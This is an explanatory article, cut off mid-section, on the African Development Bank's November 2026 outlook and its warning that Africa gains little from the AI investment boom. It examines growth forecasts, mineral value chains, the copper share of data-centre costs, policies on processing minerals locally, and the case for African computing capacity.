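# The African Development Bank's warning that Africa gains little from the AI investment boom

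## What the African Development Bank reported in November 2026

The African Development Bank (AfDB) lends money for development projects across Africa, such as roads, power lines and water systems. On 13 November 2026 it published an economic outlook that raised its growth forecast for the continent but warned that African economies gain only modestly from the AI investment boom. This boom is the worldwide surge of spending on AI chips, the data centres that house them, the power they need and the companies that build AI. The AfDB argued that African countries take part in it mainly by selling raw materials.

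African states own most of the AfDB, and states from other continents own the rest. It is based in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, and provided $11 billion in financing in 2025, according to allAfrica's *AM2026* (2026). Governments and investors read its forecasts partly because it lends to the countries it writes about.

### Two outlooks a year, and a bigger one in May

The November document belongs to *Africa's Macroeconomic Performance and Outlook*, a twice-yearly AfDB series with a fairly short-range view of growth, prices, budgets and risks. The AfDB also publishes the annual *African Economic Outlook*, which it launches in May at its annual meetings and calls its flagship report in *Africa's Growth Holds Firm Amid Global Turbulence, Says 2026 African Economic Outlook* (2026). That report has room for longer arguments. In this year's edition, Semafor reported, the AfDB argued that African economies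 need growth of 7% or more for decades to meet their goals on jobs and poverty.

The African Development Bank revises its May forecasts in its November edition. Last November, it raised its forecasts by 0.3 percentage points (African Development Bank, 2025). APAnews covered this year's March edition, which came out before the flagship report.

Most of what the AfDB wrote in November 2026 has reached the public through press accounts. *Afrique : la BAD relève sa prévision de croissance à 4,6 % pour 2026* (Moussa D., 2026), on the news site Les Afriques, gives the main figures. Fodé Bakary Camara, a reporter at the Senegalese site PressAfrik, quotes the text in several articles. Both write in French, so the English quotations from the November update are translated from their articles.

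### A better forecast than in May

The AfDB now expects Africa's real GDP, the value of everything its economies produce in a year with price changes removed, to grow by 4.6% in 2026 and 4.5% in 2027. In May it had forecast 4.2% for 2026 and described the year as a slowdown. The run of forecasts over twelve months looks like this:

| Published | Report | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
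| November 2025 | Performance and Outlook, update | 4.2% | 4.3% | not given | African Development Bank |
| March 2026 | Performance and Outlook | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.5% | APAnews |
| May 2026 | African Economic Outlook | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% | African Development Bank |
| November 2026 | Performance and Outlook, update | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.5% | Moussa D. |

The AfDB has barely changed its figure for 2027, but it has raised its figure for 2026, apparently reversing May's reduction within six months.

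The upgrade varies by region. According to Moussa D., the growth forecasts for East Africa and North Africa each rose 0.7 percentage points from May, and southern Africa's rose 0.6. West Africa's forecast is unchanged since May, as Camara reported in *Afrique de l’Ouest : 14 pays sur 15 à plus de 4 %* (2026), though 14 of its 15 countries should still grow by at least 4%. East Africa has the highest forecast, at 6.7%. In July, the AfDB forecast 5.9% for that region, according to Xinhua's *AfDB forecasts Kenya's economy to grow 4.6 pct in 2026* (2026).

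Camara (2026), in *Afrique : la BAD prévoit 4,6 % de croissance en 2026*, attributes the improvement to extractive industries, a rebound in tourism and traffic through the Suez Canal, which supported growth in East and North Africa. Egypt's own figures show that canal activity rose 47.5% in July to September 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Agence Afrique's *L’économie égyptienne affiche un taux de croissance 4,9 % au premier trimestre 2026/27*. Of these sources of growth, only the extractive industries have a possible link to AI. Mines sell some of their metal into the AI supply chain, so demand from data centres may explain part of the extractive growth, though how much is hard to say.

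The AfDB also expects average inflation to fall from 13.4% in 2025 to 9.5% in 2026 and 8.9% in 2027, although twelve economies would still have double-digit inflation this year. It expects the average budget deficit to narrow from 4.5% of GDP in 2025 to 4.3% in 2026 and 4.0% in 2027. According to the headline on Camara's article, 22 countries are under threat of debt distress, meaning that their governments may be unable to service their debts.

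Other forecasts are similar but cover only sub-Saharan Africa, which leaves out most of the north. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 4.5% there in 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The World Bank expects 4.3%, but only 1.8% per person because population growth absorbs more than half of the expansion, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Economic Growth Insufficient to Reduce Poverty* (2026). Given population growth and the AfDB's own yardstick of 7%, an extra 0.4 points is welcome but does not change much.

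### War, weather and technology

The AfDB attributes this path to three forces that affect countries unequally: the conflict in the Middle East, repeated climate shocks, and technology-driven world growth with limited spillovers to Africa. A spillover is an effect that growth or investment in one economy has on another.

The conflict affects African economies through commodity prices. Oil exporters earn more when the price of crude rises, while importers pay more for fuel, and then for transport and anything else that needs it. In its July report on Kenya, the AfDB named rising fuel costs as one cause of that country's slowdown. In its May forecasts for the continent, the AfDB assumed the shock would last two to three months, according to BizCommunity's *African Development Bank Highlights Resilient Growth And Recovery Prospects Across The Continent* (2026). In its November update, as quoted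 by Camara, the AfDB reported that some African countries had built up energy reserves before the conflict, which limited how much the higher world price of crude affected them.

The near-term climate danger is El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world. The AfDB expects the 2026–27 episode to be among the strongest on record. It could bring both floods and droughts and cut farm output by 20% to 50%, with the main growing areas of southern and East Africa most exposed, according to PressAfrik's *Afrique : la BAD redoute un « super El Niño »* (2026). About 62 million people in these regions already need humanitarian aid. The 2023–24 episode cost farmers $1.93 billion. In July, the AfDB's top climate expert put the cost of the new episode at $10 billion to $20 billion across the affected countries, according to Reuters' *Africa facing $10bn to $20bn economic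 hit from 'super' El Niño* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because the 2023–24 figure counts only farm losses. A fall in farm output of close to 50% would put the 2027 growth forecast in serious doubt.

The AfDB criticizes the technology boom for benefiting Africa too little, not for doing damage as war and drought do.

Nvidia, the company that sells the leading AI chips, has passed $50 billion in revenue in a single quarter, most of it from data centres. At that rate, it takes in the equivalent of the AfDB's entire financing for 2025 in about 20 days. This is only one supplier's revenue, and it excludes spending on buildings, power stations and salaries. Even a small share of such spending would make a noticeable difference to an economy.

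### What the AfDB wrote about AI

The AfDB's passage on AI is short, at least as it appears in *Intelligence artificielle : l’Afrique peut gagner 1 000 milliards de dollars d’ici 2035* (Camara, 2026). It contains five claims, some in the AfDB's own words in French and others in Camara's paraphrase.

The AfDB says African economies "have a limited presence in these activities" (translated from the French). Camara identifies these activities as the technology investment and AI-related productivity gains that increasingly drive world growth. The claim therefore covers both building AI and getting more done with it, and a country can use AI productively without building it.

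African economies take part in the AI boom "mainly as suppliers of raw materials with low value added" (translated). Value added is what a business earns beyond the cost of the inputs it buys. For example, if a mine spends $40 on fuel and supplies and sells its ore for $100, it adds $60 of value. If the metal ends up in a piece of data-centre equipment that sells for $2,000, the other $1,900 goes to the smelters, component makers, designers and assemblers, and to their other suppliers. Economists call this sequence of steps a value chain. GDP is a sum of value added, so a country that only mines the ore counts only the value added at that step. The word "mainly" allows for exceptions, and Africa does have data centres and software companies of its own.

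Camara then says the continent records "only modest gains in the current acceleration of the global technology cycle" (translated). The sentence includes no figure for these gains, and a good one would be hard to find because nobody records whether a tonne of copper will end up in a data centre, a car or a house. Camara links this claim to the previous one with "en conséquence" (as a result). The link is plausible but open to doubt, since a raw-material supplier can do very well in a boom if prices rise far enough, and a country with no minerals can gain by using the technology. Selling ore is one reason for small gains, but low use of AI at home could be another, and it would need a quite different remedy.

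In Camara's paraphrase, Africa should benefit little from the AI investment boom in the short or medium term. Because this is not a direct quotation, the exact time frame may be unreliable.

The last claim is that an inclusive deployment of AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035. This estimate comes from a report the AfDB published in 2025, according to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026). It assumes good conditions and is not part of the growth forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

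The English headline of Whitehead (2026), *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*, published on the news site iAfrica, is starker than the French text. The summary below it is closer to the French, saying that Africa captures "only limited benefits" from the boom in AI and computing. The difference matters because if Africa were missing out altogether, any policy that gave it access to the boom would be an improvement, but if it already gains something through mineral sales, a policy that puts those sales at risk could reduce its income.

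The UN Economic Commission for Africa also warned in April that many economies that rely on commodity exports are largely unprepared for the shift AI is bringing, according to Semafor's *Africa ‘needs capital’ to reap AI boom* (2026). The commission added that natural resources give African states some leverage over how that shift goes, a point that doesn't appear in Camara's quotations from the AfDB.

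### How a boom abroad reaches an economy

Whether "modest" is the right word depends on the four main ways that spending in, say, Texas or Taiwan can raise incomes in Zambia or Senegal.

**Exports.** Data centres need metal for wiring, cooling and power supply, so building them raises demand for mined metals. Mines then produce more, hire some people, pay taxes and royalties, and buy from local firms. The AfDB is referring to this process when it writes about raw materials, and it does happen. The World Bank says strong external demand and good prices for oil, minerals and other commodities have supported growth in sub-Saharan Africa this year, as allAfrica reported from Nigeria. It also cautions that growth from extractive industries often has weak links to jobs and household incomes. Modern mines use a lot of machinery and relatively few workers, and where foreign companies own them, much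 of the profit leaves the country. GDP still includes that profit, so a mining boom can raise GDP more than it raises local incomes.

**Inward investment.** Foreign companies may put money into African mines, power plants, networks or data centres. Construction brings temporary work and orders, and the finished asset can go on producing. The boost to the local economy is smaller than the announced sum because money for imported chips and machinery is spent elsewhere. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports that the World Bank attributes part of the region's better outlook to investment connected with the energy transition and digital technologies. This suggests that some money is arriving, though the World Bank's phrase does not separate AI from other investment. The AfDB's president, Sidi Ould Tah, was gloomier in July, when he told a ministerial forum that Africa holds over 30% of the world's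 mineral resources but attracts only about 6% of foreign direct investment and contributes about 3% of world GDP, according to *Économie : la BAD appelle l’Afrique à transformer ses minéraux critiques* (2026).

Those numbers are less damning than he made them sound. Africa produces 3% of world output and attracts 6% of foreign investment, about twice what the size of its economy would predict. That share looks low compared with its minerals or its population. The 6% figure also covers investment of every kind, so it does not show how much AI money comes to Africa.

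The AI boom can change what a country earns from exports and pays for imports even if it sells nothing to AI companies. When data-centre builders bid up the price of a metal, every exporter of that metal earns more per tonne, whoever the buyer is. The builders' demand also makes chips, transformers and other equipment more expensive for African firms. A copper exporter may therefore gain while a country with no minerals and a plan to build its own data centre loses. A country tied to the boom mainly through the price of one ore gets a small share of the reward but takes on much of the risk. In October the IMF listed a possible market correction tied to AI among the threats to the world economy. If AI companies' shares fell sharply and they cut their building plans, metal prices would probably fall too, reducing exporters' income within months.

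**Productivity.** The remaining route does not require a country to sell anything into the boom. A clinic, bank or ministry can get more done per hour by using AI developed elsewhere, just as most countries that benefited from computers never made one. But an IMF paper from July found that the growth gains from AI in sub-Saharan Africa could be negligible without better power supply, internet access and digital skills, according to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026). Exporting refined metal instead of ore would do little to remove these obstacles, so most of a country's offices and farms could still have no practical way to use AI.

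## The case for processing minerals in Africa

The AfDB's remedy for cheap raw exports is local processing, in which a country refines the minerals it mines or manufactures goods from them. Its president, Sidi Ould Tah, argued for this to Japanese companies on 12 November 2026, the day before the outlook came out, according to allAfrica's *In Tokyo, Dr Sidi Ould Tah Calls On Japanese Companies to Invest* (2026). He said Africa could become a major production hub, but that this future "will not be built solely on the export of raw materials".

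AI hardware requires metals, and African countries mine a large share of several of them. These countries bear the pollution and price risk of mining but export the metals at the stage when they are worth least. The later stages of processing and manufacturing bring factories, skills and better-paid jobs to the places where they happen. Each stage also makes the next easier to start. A town that makes copper cable, for example, has engineers, suppliers and customers that a mining town lacks.

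### From the mine to the data centre

Copper shows how the early steps work. A mine crushes its ore and separates out the copper-bearing grains to produce concentrate, a powder that is typically a quarter to a third copper. A smelter melts the concentrate into nearly pure metal, and a refinery turns that into cathodes, flat plates of about 99.99% copper. Other factories draw the cathodes into wire or shape them into busbars, the thick bars that carry current through a data centre. Electrical companies then use the copper to make transformers, switches and cooling equipment.

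The computers have their own supply chains. Component makers turn tantalum into capacitors, small parts that steady the current reaching a chip. Companies such as Nvidia design the processors, and contract chip factories called foundries make them. The most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. South Korean and American companies supply most of the memory. Assemblers such as Taiwan's Foxconn build the parts into servers and racks, and the owner of the data centre installs them.

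African countries are strong in mining, uneven in refining and nearly absent from later stages of production. The mining shares below are rounded from the US Geological Survey's estimates for 2024. DRC stands for the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

| Metal | Use in AI hardware | African share of world mining | Where refining happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Cables, busbars, transformers, cooling | DRC 14%, Zambia 3% | China over 40%, DRC about 9% |
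| Cobalt | Some backup batteries, thin layers in chips | DRC 76% | China, roughly three-quarters |
| Tantalum | Capacitors | DRC about 40%; Rwanda and Nigeria are also large producers | Mostly Asia, Europe and the United States |
| Platinum | Coatings in hard disks | South Africa about 70%, Zimbabwe about 11% | Mostly South Africa |

Cobalt and tantalum fit the AfDB's description of "raw materials with low value added" well. The DRC exports most of its cobalt as hydroxide, a crude intermediate that Chinese refiners finish. Tantalum is exported as ore concentrate, and UN investigators have found that some of the ore Rwanda exports is smuggled from the eastern DRC.

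The phrase fits platinum and copper much less well. South Africa has refined its own platinum for decades. Many mines in the DRC dissolve their ore in acid and recover the copper on site as cathode, so most of the country's copper already leaves as metal. The refining that people usually have in mind therefore already happens in Africa, although China still turns much of the copper into wire and machinery.

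Trade in finished goods is far more lopsided. Africa accounts for about 3% of the world's goods exports and well under 1% of its electronics exports, with much of the electronics coming from Morocco and Tunisia. The DRC, by contrast, supplies most of the cobalt traded internationally, because it mines three-quarters of the world's supply and uses almost none. The 30% of world mineral resources that Ould Tah cited in July is a poor guide to Africa's place in this trade, because it covers metal in the ground and combines minerals in which Africa's position ranges from dominant to minor.

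### What the copper in one megawatt is worth

Relying on minerals to share in AI spending can work only if minerals are a meaningful part of that spending. Copper is the best test because data centres use tonnes of it and its price is public.

An AI training centre outside China contains about 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, according to S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026). Most of it goes into distributing power and cooling the machines. Copper traded in London at $12,050.92 a tonne on 4 December 2026, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻's *LME伦铜跌幅扩大，现跌3.0%，最新报12050.92美元/吨* (2026). Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said centres that use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt to build, or $47 million per megawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

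39 tonnes × $12,051 = about $470,000

$470,000 ÷ $47,000,000 = 1.0%

The tonnage is the least certain input. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* reports estimates of 25 to 30 tonnes for AI centres from some analysts and up to 66 tonnes from Schneider Electric, an equipment maker whose figure includes later refits. Several copper producers, including BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan, supported S&P Global's study, so some readers may suspect its number is high. The build cost varies less. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* puts it at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. Using any of these figures would not change the answer much.

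| Assumption | Copper per megawatt | Share of build cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $470,000 | 1.0% |
| 25 to 30 tonnes | $301,000 to $362,000 | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| 47 tonnes, S&P Global's figure for Chinese designs | $566,000 | 1.2% |
| 66 tonnes | $795,000 | 1.7% |
| Copper at September's price of $14,779 | $576,000 | 1.2% |
| Build cost of $50 million | $470,000 | 0.9% |

Copper's share of the cost is probably even smaller over the life of a data centre, because owners replace servers every few years but leave most of the wiring in place. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that owning and running such a centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year. If the copper lasts as long as the building does in Epoch AI's model, it accounts for about 0.7% of that cost.

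The DRC and Zambia together mine only about 17% of the world's copper, so an average megawatt of data centre capacity contains roughly $80,000 worth of their copper, or 0.17% of the build cost. Even all the minerals in a data centre together make up a small share of its cost. *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*, by the Reuters columnist Andy Home, cites a World Economic Forum figure of 60 to 70 tonnes of minerals per megawatt. If all 70 tonnes cost as much as copper, they would come to 1.8% of the build cost. That is a rough upper limit, since aluminium is much cheaper than copper and the really expensive metals are present in tiny amounts.

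The London price is for refined cathode, so the 1% already includes everything that mines, smelters and refineries earn. A country that moved from selling concentrate to selling cathode would earn a slightly larger part of that 1%, but would not gain any of the other 99%.

Most of that money goes to the computers. In Foxconn's figures, a one-gigawatt centre holds up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, which comes to $32 billion, or 69% of the total. The broker Bernstein estimates that foundries, memory makers and the companies that equip chip factories each capture only about 3% to 4% of the spending, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. It puts the share of the foundry that makes the main processors at about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, a little over twice the $470 million that goes to the whole copper industry, even though chip foundries are among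 the hardest factories in the world to build. Income doesn't rise steadily with each step up the value chain, and the richest step, chip design, has almost nothing to do with who owns the ore.

A rough total for the continent looks similar. S&P Global estimates that data centres and the power systems that serve them used 1.1 million tonnes of copper in 2025. That copper is worth $13 billion at December's price, and the DRC and Zambia's 17% share would be about $2.3 billion. African GDP is around $3 trillion, so these direct sales would equal less than 0.1% of it. On this evidence, the AfDB's word "modest" overstates the gain.

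African countries may still have good reasons to process their minerals. About 96% of the world's copper goes to power grids, buildings, vehicles and other uses besides AI, and a smelter can sell to all of these markets. But capturing a share of AI spending is a weak reason to build one, and a government that based its AI policy on minerals would be targeting the wrong part of that spending.

Copper's small share of data-centre costs may work in sellers' favour, because builders hardly care what they pay for it. If the price doubled, their costs would rise by about 1%. Tom's Hardware describes them as among the few buyers who can't easily delay or shrink a project in response to metal prices. Sellers of something cheap and essential can often charge more for it, which is presumably the kind of leverage the UN Economic Commission for Africa had in mind in April.

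That reply fails for copper, because everyone pays the same world price, including carmakers and builders, who do care about it. If the DRC and Zambia held back supply, Chile and Peru would collect much of the gain. Data-centre engineers are also finding ways to use less copper. Home notes that fibre-optic cables between racks could save 4 to 5 tonnes per megawatt, and that Nvidia wants to move to 800-volt power, which lets a wire of the same thickness carry 157% more power. Cobalt is a better candidate for leverage because the DRC mines most of it, and the country has tried to use that position.

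### What the AfDB wants countries to do

On 10 July 2026 the AfDB brought African ministers, investors and foreign officials to Abidjan for a forum on critical minerals. Their closing statement called for local processing and for regional value chains, in which countries each handle a different step, according to allAfrica's *Africa Wants to Make Its Critical Minerals a Lever for Industrialisation* (2026). The participants wanted investment in energy and transport, better geological surveys and more predictable rules. Hanan Morsy of the UN Economic Commission for Africa argued that countries should specialise under the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement to cut trade barriers across the continent, instead of pursuing competing national plans.

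Ousmane Fall, an AfDB director, went further on 19 November, calling on African countries to stop exporting raw minerals and offering AfDB financing, training and technical help, according to allAfrica's *Sirexe 2026* (2026). He said, for example, that a tonne of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, sells for about $75 raw, about $500 after a first stage of processing and about $3,000 as aluminium, according to Agence Afrique's *La BAD presse les Etats africains à valoriser localement leurs minerais*.

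Making one tonne of aluminium takes roughly two tonnes of alumina, the intermediate product, which is made from four to five tonnes of bauxite. At Fall's prices, that bauxite is worth $300 to $375 and the alumina about $1,000. Processing the ore into metal therefore raises its value eight- to tenfold, rather than the fortyfold implied by comparing prices per tonne. This is still a large increase, but it is in revenue, not profit.

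Electricity takes up much of the value added in the last step, smelting alumina into aluminium. A smelter uses around 14 megawatt-hours of power per tonne of aluminium, which costs $700 at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour and $1,400 at 10 cents. The $2,000 gap between alumina and aluminium in Fall's example has to cover that power as well as labour, materials and the plant itself. A country can make money from smelting if it has cheap, steady power, but probably not otherwise, however much bauxite it has.

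Mozambique's Mozal smelter ran for 25 years on imported alumina because power was cheap enough to make that worthwhile. In December 2025 its owner, South32, announced that it would mothball the plant in March 2026 after failing to secure affordable electricity.

For copper, the main difficulty is competition from China, where companies have built more smelters than the world's mines can supply. Mines traditionally pay smelters a fee to process their concentrate, but so many smelters are now bidding for it that the fee has collapsed. The Chilean miner Antofagasta and a Chinese smelter agreed on a fee of zero for 2026. Smelters were still trying to secure supply even as copper's price dropped in November, according to The Northern Miner's *Copper falls below $13,000 as smelters chase supply* (2026). An African government that insists on local smelting is asking investors to enter a business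 that currently earns nothing for processing concentrate.

Smelters depend on by-products to stay in business, and the mining belt that runs through the DRC and Zambia has a use for one of them. Smelting gives off sulphur, which plants turn into sulphuric acid, and nearby mines need that acid to dissolve their ore. Smelting near the mine also saves a lot of diesel, because at least two-thirds of a truckload of concentrate isn't copper and the nearest ports are many hundreds of kilometres away. These advantages help explain why the owners of Kamoa-Kakula, a very large mine in the DRC, built a smelter there with a capacity of 500,000 tonnes a year, which started up at the end of 2025. The smelter made economic sense because of the mine's size, its location and its neighbours' need for acid, and few African mines can match all three.

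Scale is the best argument for the regional approach. A smelter of that size needs more copper than most countries mine, and cobalt or tantalum refineries also need a steady supply and nearby customers. If Zambia, the DRC and their neighbours shared plants, each plant could run at full capacity. But some governments would have to accept that the smelter, its jobs and the political credit would go to a neighbouring country. The criticism of fragmented national approaches in the July statement suggests that ministers know how hard this is.

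The World Bank is more cautious. It accepts that governments can help particular industries grow, but only if they do so sparingly, set clear targets and can withdraw support that isn't working. In *Smarter industrial policy can advance Africa’s economic transformation and create jobs* (2026), it warns that without reliable infrastructure, skilled workers and regional markets, such policies risk producing "isolated enclaves". Past attempts in Africa often failed because governments lacked the money and administrative capacity to carry them out, according to the bank's *Africa Economic Update April 2026* (2026). A smelter with its own power plant, foreign managers and a rail line to the port could easily become such an enclave, raising exports but changing little in the surrounding town.

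### Two countries that restricted raw exports

A government that can't attract processors may try to force them to come. Indonesia did this with nickel, a metal used in stainless steel and batteries. It banned exports of nickel ore in January 2020, and Chinese companies that depended on the ore built smelters in Indonesia. According to the government, nickel exports rose from about $3 billion a year to more than $30 billion within a few years.

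African ministers want to repeat Indonesia's success with nickel, but that success had drawbacks. Chinese companies own much of the new capacity, so a good deal of the profit leaves the country. The smelters burn large amounts of coal. They also produced so much nickel that the world price slumped, which hurt Indonesia as well as other producers.

Indonesia also had unusual advantages. It held so much of the world's nickel ore that buyers had few other suppliers, it had plenty of cheap coal, and its smelters are near the sea, within easy reach of China. The DRC dominates cobalt even more than Indonesia dominated nickel, but it is short of electricity and its mines are deep inland.

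The DRC intervened with a different aim, to raise the price of cobalt, which was in heavy oversupply. The government suspended all cobalt exports on 22 February 2025. In October it replaced the suspension with quotas that allow 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027, compared with about 220,000 tonnes mined in 2024. By the end of 2025 the price had more than doubled.

That proved that the DRC can move the market, though the gain is smaller than it looks. With sales cut from 220,000 tonnes to 96,600, the price has to rise to about 2.3 times its previous level to keep revenue the same. The unsold cobalt, in the ground or in storage, still has some value because the country can sell it later. But high prices also encourage battery makers to switch to cobalt-free designs, as many had already started to do. A quota on total exports also gives refiners little reason to move to the DRC. Building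 a plant in Indonesia was the only way for buyers to get as much of its nickel as they wanted, but the DRC's quotas made cobalt scarce wherever it was refined.

Both cases matter less for the AI boom than they seem to. Neither country moved into electronics as a result, and more expensive cobalt barely affects the cost of a data centre.

### If the AI boom ends

If the AI boom turns out to be a bubble, Africa's weak ties to it mean the continent has little to lose, judging only by how much metal AI companies buy. S&P Global estimates that data centres used about 4% of the world's copper in 2025. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026 is lower, at 740,000 tonnes or 2.1% of demand, according to SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026). If builders cancelled half of their projects, copper producers would lose perhaps 1% or 2% of their sales.

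Copper prices fell along with technology shares in autumn 2026. Copper had reached a record $14,779 a tonne in early September, according to Mining Weekly's *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026). By 6 November it was down to $13,663, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Copper Falls, Set for Worst Week Since March on AI Rout* (2026). Two weeks later it was heading for a weekly loss of about 9%, one of the worst in a decade. In New York, copper lost 15.43% over November, its largest monthly drop since September 2011, according to Morningstar's *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620* (2026). The London price on 4 December was 18% below the September record.

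AI was only one cause of the drop in copper prices. Weaker Chinese demand, a stronger dollar and fading prospects of an American import tariff on copper also contributed, according to *十年最惨一周！铜价暴跌，空头全面接管* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网财经. Albert Mackenzie, a copper analyst at Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, told the site that the AI story had been somewhat overdone from the start and that copper's price depends on much more. MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026) similarly lists tariffs, falling technology shares and doubts about AI demand. It is unclear how much each factor contributed.

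Data centres buy only 2% to 4% of the copper, but they could matter this much because supply and demand were already close to balance. The International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, expected a shortfall of about 150,000 tonnes in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Data centres' 740,000 tonnes is almost five times that, so losing even a quarter of it would turn the shortage into a small surplus. Investors had also bet on the demand before it arrived, so when they changed their minds, the price fell without anyone having to cancel a data centre.

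The DRC and Zambia together mine about 4 million tonnes of copper a year. A fall of $2,700 a tonne, if it lasted for a year, would cut the value of that output by about $11 billion, nearly five times the roughly $2.3 billion their copper earns directly from data centres. Even if doubts about AI account for only a quarter of the drop, that share of the loss would exceed the direct sales. African copper exporters are therefore much more exposed to the AI boom than their direct sales to data centres suggest.

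Exporters had gained when the same effect raised prices. At the end of November, copper in New York still cost 4.66% more than a year earlier, so they had lost a recent windfall but were not yet worse off than in late 2025. The drop may also reverse. McKay (2026), in *Copper's AI wobble is a blip as squeeze set to continue*, reports that analysts regard it as a temporary correction and see no sign that copper itself is overheated. Home warned in June that waits of several years for a grid connection would delay or stop many announced data centres, and that the copper market might not have allowed for this. If Home is right, there could be more disappointments even without a crash.

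Exposure to falling metal prices also varies widely between countries. Copper brings in about 70% of Zambia's export earnings, so a long slump in copper prices would weaken the currency, strain the budget and make imported fuel more expensive. Kenya and Senegal would be barely affected, and might even gain from cheaper cable and transformers. The DRC is also exposed through its exports of tin, which electronics makers use in solder to attach chips to circuit boards. Tin prices fell by more than 12% in the week that copper lost 9%.

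Smelting copper locally would do little to protect a country from a fall in copper prices, because the prices of concentrate and refined copper move together. A country that borrowed to build a smelter would still lose income in the next slump, and would also have a loan to repay. Making cable or transformers would help more, since manufacturers can usually pass on changes in the metal price, but those factories need skilled workers and large customers nearby.

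## The case for building computing capacity in Africa

Computers account for about 69% of the cost of an AI data centre, and a copper exporter gets none of that money, however well it refines its metal. Some African companies, officials and consultants would rather African countries focus on computing, by hosting data centres and, where possible, owning them and the AI chips inside.

Hamid Maher, a senior partner at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), argues that unless Africa owns its infrastructure, it "risks becoming a consumer rather than a creator" of technology (Malinga, 2026, *AI investment gap threatens Africa's future growth*). BCG's complaint about data is similar to the AfDB's about ore. Africa would export it raw and buy back expensive AI services. The most active company in this camp is Cassava Technologies, a network and data-centre group founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive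 Masiyiwa. Its technology chief, Ahmed El Beheiry, wants African businesses to be "the architects" of global technology (Cassava Technologies, *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*). Cassava has a commercial interest in this because it rents AI chips to such businesses.

### What a local data centre would offer

The argument usually puts control over data first. Most African data is stored on servers in Europe and North America, where foreign law applies to it. Tech Economy, a Nigerian business site, cites the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from any company under US jurisdiction, wherever the company stores it. American authorities could therefore demand patient records that an African health ministry keeps with an American cloud company.

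But moving the records to an American company's building in Nairobi would leave them just as exposed, because this law applies to the company wherever its servers are. To protect the records, the ministry needs an operator outside US jurisdiction or encryption to which only it holds the keys. Njaaga reports in *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data* that Kenya this year got what its backers call the country's first sovereign cloud. How well any such service protects data from US law depends partly on who owns the operator.

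Relying on foreign providers also puts access at risk, because a provider can raise its prices, drop a service or obey an order to cut a country off. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that would have capped sales of AI chips to most countries, and the Trump administration scrapped them that May. Chips already installed in Cape Town would have kept working. But local chips can only run models that their developers let others host, which rules out the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia allows this for Nemotron, which Cassava was installing on local servers in October, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*.

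Local servers also respond faster. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so every 1,000 km between user and server adds 10 milliseconds to a round trip. The cable route from Cape Town to London is roughly 14,000 km, so the delay is at least 140 milliseconds. That is enough to make a spoken conversation with a machine feel slightly unnatural, and it adds up for a payment company that sends several requests in a row to check for fraud. It hardly matters to someone who waits five seconds for a chatbot to write an email. Nairobi is more than 4,000 km from Cape Town, so a South African site helps Kenyan users much less than South African ones.

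The cost argument for building locally starts with how few African developers have their own AI chips. On Zindi, a platform where data scientists compete to solve problems, 95% of members use laptops without such chips or borrow chips through Google's cloud, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. But renting chips in Africa currently costs more than renting them abroad. An hour on an Nvidia H100 cost about $13.55 in Africa in May 2026, compared with a world average of $7.32, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Eight chips for a week would cost about $18,200 in Africa and $9,800 at the world average, so renting abroad makes more sense for developers who have no legal duty to keep data at home.

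Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl collects these prices, blames the gap on limited supply and expensive energy, but energy can explain very little of it. A chip that draws 1.2 kilowatts needs about 2 kilowatt-hours for each hour of work, counting cooling and other overheads at a typical African site. At 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs 24 cents, while the price gap is $6.23. Scarcity, costly finance and weak competition probably account for most of the rest, and more chips would ease at least some of these problems. Local computing isn't cheap yet, but it could become cheaper if companies built a lot more of it.

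The jobs argument is weaker. Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava in South Africa and Botswana, told ITWeb that developers building on its chips will need teams, and that Cassava will need people to support the platform. A large data centre typically employs only one or two hundred people once it is running. The developers could be far more numerous, but most could do the same work on chips in Frankfurt. BCG counts about 62,000 AI specialists in Africa, and many already work remotely for employers overseas.

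### Africa's share of the world's data centres

Africa has about 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, which the industry measures by how much electricity the computers can draw. Africa had 410 megawatts of the world's 59,962 in 2025, or 0.7%, according to Knight Frank's *Data Centres* (2026). Knight Frank, a property consultancy, expects the share to stay at 0.7% in 2026, with 547 megawatts of 73,631. The Africa Data Centres Association, an industry body, counts 360 active megawatts, or 0.6% of the world total, as ITWeb reported.

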